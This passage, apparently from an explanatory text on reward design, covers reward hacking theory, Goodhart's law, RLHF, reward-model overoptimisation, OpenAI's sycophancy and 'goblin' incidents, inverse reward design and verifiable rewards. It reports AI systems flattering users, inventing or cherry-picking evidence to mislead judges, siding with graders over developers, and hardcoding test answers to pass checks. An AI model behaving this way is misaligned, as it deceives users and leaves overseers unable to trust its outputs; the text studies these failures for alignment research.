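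At the middle of the square, (0.5, 0.5), the true return is 1 and the proxy return is 1.5. The points where the true return is 1 form a line that slopes down at 45 degrees. The points where the proxy return is 1.5 form a steeper line, which falls two units for every unit to the right. These lines cross at the middle and divide the square into four wedges. Both returns are higher than at the middle in the upper-right wedge and lower in the opposite one. In each of the two thin wedges between the lines, one return is higher and the other is lower. For example, the point (0.6, 0.35) lies in a thin wedge and has a true return of 0.95 and a proxy return of 1.55. By cleaning the kitchen slightly more and vacuuming less, the robot raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

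The thin wedges vanish only if the two lines coincide or one of the rewards is constant. If the lines coincide and both returns rise on the same side, the two rewards rank every policy identically, so the proxy is effectively the same as the true reward. If the returns rise on opposite sides, one ranking is the reverse of the other. A constant reward has no such line because it treats all policies alike, so an agent can't learn anything from it.

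The same argument works with more states and actions, with flat surfaces in a space of many dimensions replacing the lines. A policy that gives every action some probability can be adjusted to shift its visit counts slightly in any direction the environment allows, so it can always reach a point between two surfaces that differ. Over all such policies, two rewards are therefore unhackable only if one is constant or both rank every policy the same way. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

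If the household robot may only do each job always or never, four policies remain: doing nothing, only the vacuuming, only the kitchen, or both. Their true returns are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and their proxy returns are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The proxy is unhackable because it breaks the tie between the two single jobs but never reverses the true ranking. Skalse and colleagues prove that any true reward has a useful unhackable proxy when the set of policies is finite and the policies don't all have the same visit counts. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't help, because these sets still contain policies that can be adjusted slightly in every direction.

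### What the theorem leaves open

The household proxy is hackable, but a robot that maximised it would do no harm. It would clean the kitchen every morning and vacuum every evening, which is also what the family wants most. The theorem proves that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Whether training ever makes such a change depends on where training starts and how it proceeds, and neither is part of the definition of hackability.

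The definition also ignores how large the harm is, and it counts disagreements in both directions. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead of doing the dishes would have a low proxy return and a very high true one. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover such a policy. They call their definition "arguably too strict", and empirical results support this: four of the nine flawed proxies that Pan and colleagues tested did no harm.

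Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition of hacking in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hacked if the policy with the highest proxy return has a lower true return than the reference policy. By this standard, the household proxy is safe for a robot that starts in the middle of the square, because maximising it raises the true return from 1 to 2. This definition is closer to what designers want to know, but they can check it only if they have some way to measure the true reward.

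The strict theorem from Skalse and colleagues still shows that no useful reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, can guarantee that optimising it will never conflict with anything else people care about. They conclude that designers have to limit the available policies, limit how hard they optimise, or use methods other than reward. They also recommend testing a policy trained on a learned reward before anyone relies on it.

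### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning, it describes a pattern in which an agent trains on a proxy and its true return rises at first, then falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used the geometry of visit counts to explain why this happens and when to stop training, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

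Suppose the family now has a baby, and the vacuum cleaner wakes it. The true return becomes 2x − y, while the proxy is still 2x + y. Training moves the robot's policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which increases x by two units for every unit of y.

| Point in training | x (kitchen) | y (vacuuming) | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
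| Policy reaches the edge of the square | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the first stretch, the robot does more of both jobs, and the benefit of a clean kitchen outweighs the noise. At the edge, it already cleans the kitchen every morning, so it can raise the proxy further only by vacuuming more, which lowers the true return. With many states and actions, the policy can reach many such edges. Training changes direction at each one and may begin to lower the true return.

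In small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees with randomly chosen rewards, Karwowski and colleagues found that optimizing a proxy first raised and then lowered the true return in 19.3% of cases. This shows that the effect doesn't need an unusual environment, though the figure is not an estimate for real projects, where people choose rewards deliberately. The drop was less likely when the proxy was closer to the true reward.

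They measure closeness by an angle. Each reward is an arrow pointing in the direction in which its return rises fastest, and an angle of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically. If designers know that the angle is at most θ, they can avoid the drop by stopping as soon as

gain in proxy return ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow

The left side is the rate at which the proxy is rising, and the length of the arrow is the maximum rate at which it could rise. For the family with the baby, θ is about 53 degrees, so the threshold, sin θ, is 0.8. Along the edge of the square the proxy rises at only 45% of its maximum rate, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true return is at its peak of 1.25. If the designers had known that the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would have been 34% and training would have continued. Continuing would have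 been right, because every true reward within 20 degrees of the proxy gives vacuuming a positive value.

The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it can stop training too soon. It stops when any true reward within the angle might start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also can't steer training toward a better policy. The family would most like a robot that always cleans the kitchen and never vacuums, for a true return of 2, but training on this proxy doesn't produce one. The biggest practical difficulty is estimating the angle, θ, which requires evidence about the true reward, such as expert judgements. If designers underestimate θ, the rule may offer no protection. Other researchers had already found the same rise and fall in language models trained on learned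 rewards.

### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

Theorems about optimal policies describe which behaviour would earn the most reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people wrongly treat these theorems as descriptions of a trained agent's goals. During training, reward changes the agent's network to make the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which shapes an object but is not the object's purpose.

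Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever in the network led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. The robot might later work out that it could press the button itself. But if training has given it the goal of clearing up rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, because rewarding itself for doing so would train it to stop clearing up. Turner adds that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people care more about their friends, food and children than about how many copies of their genes they pass on.

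Some learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest return, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. An agent in the real world can't do that, and some actions might destroy it. An agent trained on a hackable proxy may therefore never find the hack, just as the daughter with the pedometer might never have thought of the dog. Conversely, an agent trained with a correct reward might learn the wrong goal. If the goal in training is always the only red object, the agent might learn to go to red objects.

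This weakens any argument that an agent will seek out a flaw in its reward just because the flaw exists. It doesn't affect the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which is about the returns of policies and not the motives of agents. For example, the boat in CoastRunners raced badly whether or not the agent wanted points. Turner makes a similar distinction in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. A language model that writes the expected test answers into its code has found an unintended solution, but this doesn't show that it values the reward signal for its own sake.

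Others think Turner's claim is too broad. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has also withdrawn one of the original arguments, that early in training an agent can't form the goal of getting reward because it doesn't yet have a concept of reward. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

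*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested this on language models. A model aimed at pleasing the grader and one aimed at doing the task behave alike as long as the grader rewards the right thing, so the researchers created cases where the two goals conflict. They trained models on invented documents about what the grader rewards and what users or developers want. In an example from OpenAI, the documents state that graders reward one way of writing a loop in code, while another authority wants a different way. The researchers then measured whose preference the model followed.

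They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. These versions often sided with the grader against users or developers, and did so more as training went on. Deliberately training a separate model to hack rewards raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33% to 86%. The test can't establish why a model sides with the grader, and safety training might change the result. But the results are evidence against a strong version of Turner's claim, at least for language models. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader doesn't have to find a hack by chance during training, because it can work out where the grader and the designers disagree.

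## Can a reward be learned from human judgements?

People who can't write a formula for a good backflip can usually still tell which of two attempts is better. A designer writing a reward function has to foresee the ways an attempt might go wrong, while a judge only has to look at attempts the agent has already made. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used such judgements to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the task as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The team also took two hours to write a reward by hand, based mainly on how fast the robot rotated backwards. That reward produced backflips too, but they were less elegant than those learned from human judgements.

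People can also make judgements where there is no right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Most readers will prefer one, but they can't look up the answer as they could a president's name. Lambert warns that preferences change, even while someone works through a long series of examples, and that a learned reward reduces many considerations to one number.

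### Learning from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* avoids the need to write a reward by looking for a reward function that an expert's behaviour would maximise. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed three methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and identified the main difficulty, which is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simplest example, a reward of zero for everything, which fits any expert because every policy is optimal under it.

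More plausible rewards can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose a woman cycles to work along a river, which is both the shortest route and the quietest. A reward for short trips explains her choice, and so does a reward for avoiding traffic. Watching her for another year wouldn't show which reward is right, but watching her in a town where the shortest route follows a main road would. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that even perfect information about optimal behaviour isn't enough to identify the reward. They also show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can identify it if the expert's choices include some randomness.

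Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that the ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. A robot that only travels to the same office could use either of the cyclist's rewards, but the choice would matter for a robot sent to the other town.

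Demonstrations have other limits. An expert who always builds perfect block towers gives no evidence about whether a short, stable tower is better than a tall, wobbly one. For some tasks, such as a backflip on one mechanical leg, nobody can give a demonstration.

### Learning from comparisons

For the backflip, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare pairs of one- or two-second video clips. People could pick the better clip, call the two equal, or say they couldn't compare them. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict their answers, and the agent trained on the rewards this model predicted. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept judging new behaviour as the agent improved.

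The reward model gives each step a reward. If r_A and r_B are its totals for clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose A's total is 2 and B's is 1. The probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Equal totals would give 0.5, and a lead of 3 would give 0.95. Training reduces a loss equal to −log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so a surprising answer changes the network more than an expected one. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95% and limits the effect of a single mistaken answer.

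The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so comparisons also leave the reward partly ambiguous. Adding 10 to the reward for every step wouldn't change the predictions, because both clips have the same number of steps. But if the agent could end the run early, the extra 10 per step would give it a reason to keep going. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks because an ending can reveal part of the goal.

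The robot learned to do backflips and land upright from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. In that time, the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward.

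Results on seven Atari games were mixed. Agents trained with 5,500 human comparisons improved on most games but failed to clear the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than the same kind of agent trained on the score. An untrained agent rarely overtakes another car, and people in effect shaped the reward by giving it credit for getting closer.

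People have to keep judging the agent's behaviour throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, some agents in Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and it received no later judgements marking the long rallies as bad.

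### The hand that only appeared to grasp

In another of OpenAI's experiments, a robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges see depth.

More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't have fixed the problem in the grasping task, because the judges were rewarding what they saw. The reward model could have predicted every judgement correctly and still rewarded the wrong behaviour. In Pong, by contrast, the reward model had failed to capture what people wanted. A learned reward can therefore go wrong because the model mispredicts people's judgements or because those judgements are mistaken about the intended objective.

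### How far can a reward model be trusted?

Developers now use the same method, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), to train language models. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of optimising a language model too hard for such scores.

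Asking people to judge the results at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion adjustable weights instead. They treated its score, which they called the "gold" reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the gold score.

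They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far each method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, these curves fitted the gold score R:

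Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The gold score R starts at 0. α mostly sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. Both α and β depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β). The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

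If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4) corresponds to choosing from about 148 responses.

| Responses to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises with every row of the table, so someone who watched only that score would think that 60,000 responses were best. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

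One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, the proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top response among 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris, and it scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The top response among 30,000 was about a pothole. It scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model, so the gold model also ranked it above the sponge. The experiment measures the gap between the two reward models, but not the additional gap between the gold model and people.

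Random error in the proxy doesn't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and the error follow bell curves of the same width. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then expected to score 1 point above average on the gold score, so choosing responses with higher proxy scores still raises the gold score, though by less than the proxy suggests. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

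Larger reward models reached higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted little better than chance. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model, a common precaution, had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from the original model, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

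### Later work on overoptimisation

Some methods now skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's comparisons, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall with these methods. It also notes that Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the amount of comparison data affects the curves. Such a law would help developers decide how many comparisons to pay for.

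It is also unclear how the language model's own size affects overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes, and the larger gained less from optimisation but peaked at nearly the same distance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a later result in which a model with 6.9 billion weights overoptimised less than one with 1 billion when both were trained without a separate reward model. But in Pan and colleagues' experiments with hand-written rewards, more capable agents often did more harm. The models Gao and colleagues tested were far less capable than today's. They caution that these models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that their laws may break down for models that can.

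A common remedy, described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), is to train several reward models and trust their scores less where they disagree. Another is to collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.69βd, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes retraining as a way to slow overoptimisation, and reports that its gains shrink.

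Newer reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set separately from the quality of the language model trained with it. A reward model can score well on the test set and still produce a poor language model, because the test set doesn't contain the odd responses that optimisation will find.

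### Goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors and didn't seem alarming at the time.

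The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

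The instructions explained some of this, but mentions had also been growing from one model to the next, so the team suspected the training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

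OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit also appeared without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, and OpenAI concludes that the style had carried over. It also describes a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of its answers then became examples for later training, which strengthened the habit. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

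OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. It mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to reduce these mentions.

The reward was a proxy for playfulness, and it may have scored any one answer correctly, since a goblin can be funny. The fault was visible only across many answers. A person or program that scores one answer at a time can't tell that the same joke has appeared in thousands of others. OpenAI doesn't say how it computed the style reward, so the case isn't evidence about human raters in particular.

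### When people like the wrong answer

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's early account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI didn't establish how much each contributed.

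OpenAI's checks missed the problem, partly because they relied on similar judgements. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the model based on the users' response. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since said it will test for sycophancy and may block a launch over a model's behaviour even when trial results are good.

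The users who pressed thumbs-up presumably liked the answers, but it was a mistake to treat that as a sign that the answers were good for them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a single default personality can't suit everyone. That would be true even if every rating were sincere and well considered.

### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

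An error in a persuasive argument is harder to notice than flattery, which users can often recognise once someone points it out. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes such errors more convincing. A language model either answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, or wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew the right answers, but the human judges had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten to judge a program.

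For the story questions, the researchers trained with two reward models, a general one based on people's preferences between chatbots and one trained on judgements of similar arguments. For programs, a pilot study had found that people mostly ran a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded passing the two easiest. The table shows changes in percentage points after training.

| Task and reward | Answers the judges approved | Wrong answers the judges accepted |
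|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | +23.5 |
| Stories, specialised reward model | +6.0 | +24.1 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | +18.3 |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. Judges reported that the trained model invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories, and its programs became harder to read.

These results are much weaker evidence than they appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models weren't given the stories at all, so they could only reward answers for sounding right, and the language model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and made other changes, including switching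 to a newer language model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. They also found cut-off text in about a third of the programming problems but didn't test a corrected version. When they put the cuts back into their new setup, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as it had in the original, so the newer model or another of their changes also affected the result.

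Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. The original experiment is still useful for understanding cases where the model can learn only to persuade, because neither it nor the reward model has enough information to find the truth. This is a poor description of a well-built training setup for story questions, but it may be accurate for tasks that no judge can check.

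### A more capable judge

In 2016, Paul Christiano, who led the work on comparisons, had proposed that the overseer judging an agent should be more capable than the agent, because an agent can exploit its judge's blind spots. The overseer's estimate of what is good would then be the best one available to the agent. In the grasping task, the camera angle would not have fooled a judge who knew the position of every joint.

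Christiano's own example shows why an overseer more capable than the agent may still be unable to judge its work. Suppose the agent has to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with small changes. The agent needs to have seen only that one picture. The overseer doesn't know how the agent produced the drawing, so to rule out copying it has to compare the drawing with every existing picture.

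The overseer therefore also needs to see how the agent reached its result. This is easy if the agent looked up the original while drawing, because a record can show that. It is hard if the agent memorised the picture during training, because the copy is spread across the network's weights. Christiano suggests training the agent to explain its work usefully to the overseer, for instance by pointing out similar pictures. But an honest explanation will sometimes lower the agent's score, so the reward for good drawings conflicts with the reward for useful explanations. He had no complete solution.

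The proposal also needs an overseer more capable than the agent, and perhaps no unaided person is more capable than the strongest agents. Christiano hoped to create such an overseer by having a person work with AI assistants. Language models already do much of the grading, but grading a model doesn't by itself make them better informed than that model.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes another approach, in which the agent treats the hand-written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to meet only dirt and grass, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. In use, the robot comes across lava, which the reward doesn't mention. If the robot simply maximises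 this reward, it takes the short route through the lava.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in training)

The "true return in training" is what the designer would really get if a robot followed her written reward in the environment she wrote it for. A higher β means she is more skilled at writing rewards and less likely to choose a poor one. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the reward she wrote to the ones she might have meant. There was no lava in training, so a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The robot therefore cannot infer from the written reward whether she wanted it to avoid lava.

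Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to three possible rewards for stepping on lava, and every step reduces its total reward by 1. It can reach the target in four steps, one of them on lava, or go around the lava in eight.

| Possible reward for lava | Through the lava | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

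Even a robot that is uncertain about the reward would cross the lava if it chose the plan with the best average, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the plan with the best worst case, which takes it around the lava. In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot received only raw sensor readings and had no category for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a program that sorted terrain into the known types. The program could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robots, and the sorting made it harder for the cautious robots to infer which rewards the designer might have meant.

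The same caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer when it is unsure. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the designer answer a series of questions that compare possible rewards. The original method is also slow in complicated environments, because the robot has to plan in the training environment for many candidate rewards. It also requires the true reward to be among the candidates.

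The bigger problem may be that inverse reward design assumes designers write rewards that work in the training environment. That holds in the lava example, where the reward fails only somewhere new. But in the study by Booth and colleagues, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy failed in the environment they wrote it for. The boat in CoastRunners also went wrong on the course where it trained. An agent that trusted its designers' skill would treat the fact that its reward favoured circling in the lagoon as evidence that they wanted it to circle.

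## How far do checkable answers in mathematics and code go?

If a maths problem has one numerical answer, a program can grade it without a human judge. The program compares the model's answer with the correct one and returns 1 or 0, so the model gains nothing by sounding convincing. A *verifiable reward* is one that a program computes by checking the result. Developers now rely on such rewards to train language models to reason and to write software.

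### DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model called R1-Zero with no other kind of reward. DeepSeek started with a model that had learned to predict text and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program scored them. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where the program could find it and compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, the program ran the model's code on prepared tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and final answer in separate, marked sections.

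DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, in which an answer with reward r gets this credit:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 have the right format, so the format reward cancels out. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an A of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its A is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Someone therefore has to find problems of the right difficulty, whereas self-play in Go keeps the opponent at the right strength.

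Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Later models have performed much better, but the result showed that a model could learn a great deal from checks on its final answers. R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its work, although DeepSeek had not directly rewarded either change.

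DeepSeek avoided reward models for these problems because it had observed that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining a reward model takes computing power and complicates the process. It did use reward models for R1, the more polished successor, on general requests that no program could check, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. It found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

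R1-Zero's reward was still a proxy. The model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which was often hard to read, and nothing in the reward discouraged this. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. The accuracy reward also doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which happens to be right, and a model that did the same would get the full reward.

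### Proof checkers

A *proof checker* checks the reasoning as well as the answer. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. It would reject crossing out the sixes, because that is not a valid way to simplify fractions.

A proof checker's reward comes close to the exact result in Go. As long as the checker has no bugs and the agent can't tamper with it, the agent can earn the reward only by submitting a valid proof. Checking is also usually quick, even if the proof took years to find. But learning can be harder than in Go, because every game of Go has a winner, whereas nearly all attempts at a difficult theorem fail and earn the same 0. An agent in Montezuma's Revenge has the same problem when it can't find the first key.

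Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from this kind of reward. It searched for proofs in Lean and trained on the ones that Lean accepted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, though some took up to three days. People had first translated the problems into Lean.

Other automatic checks have led to new mathematics. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had language models propose changes to programs and used other programs to score the results. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. AI systems have since become much better at mathematics, so their lack of ability is no longer the main reason to doubt such rewards.

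A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Suppose someone enters it for "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. Then a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 is a solution for every n, and the checker will correctly accept a one-line refutation. An agent rewarded for proving or refuting the statement would get full reward without proving Fermat's theorem. Mathematicians can catch this mistake in a famous theorem by reading one line, but such mistakes are harder to catch in a new result that depends on dozens of new definitions, any of which may be slightly wrong.

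The checker also doesn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving. It accepts a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts one of a deep result, so an agent rewarded for each accepted theorem would earn the most by proving trivial ones. Developers therefore have to supply the statements or find some measure of mathematical interest, which would be another proxy. Deciding what mathematics to do is an open-ended task, even though proving a given statement has a clear test of success, as Go does. Mathematicians also want proofs they can understand and reuse.

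### A program that passes its tests

Software rarely comes with a formal statement of everything it should do. Developers usually write tests instead, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Tests therefore check only a sample of the behaviour the developers want.

Suppose a developer wants a program that recognises leap years. Every fourth year is a leap year, except that a century year counts only if it is divisible by 400. The developer tests programs on the years 2000, 2023 and 2024. One agent writes a program that answers "leap" whenever the year is divisible by 4. Another writes a program that stores the answers for the three tested years and answers "not leap" for every other year.

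| Year | Tested? | Correct answer | Divisible by 4 | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yes | Leap | Leap | Leap |
| 2023 | Yes | Not leap | Not leap | Not leap |
| 2024 | Yes | Leap | Leap | Leap |
| 2028 | No | Leap | Leap | Not leap |
| 2100 | No | Not leap | Leap | Not leap |

Both programs pass every test and earn a reward of 1. The first contains an honest mistake and is wrong in 3 years out of 400. The second is an example of reward hacking and is wrong in nearly a quarter of all years. More tests would soon expose the second program, but a developer who tested 100 random years would still miss the first program's error about 47% of the time.

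A proof could cover every year. The developer would write the leap-year rule in a formal language and have a checker confirm that the program always follows it. Engineers do this for some critical software. But the formal rule might be wrong, and few people could write down everything they want from a website or a spreadsheet.

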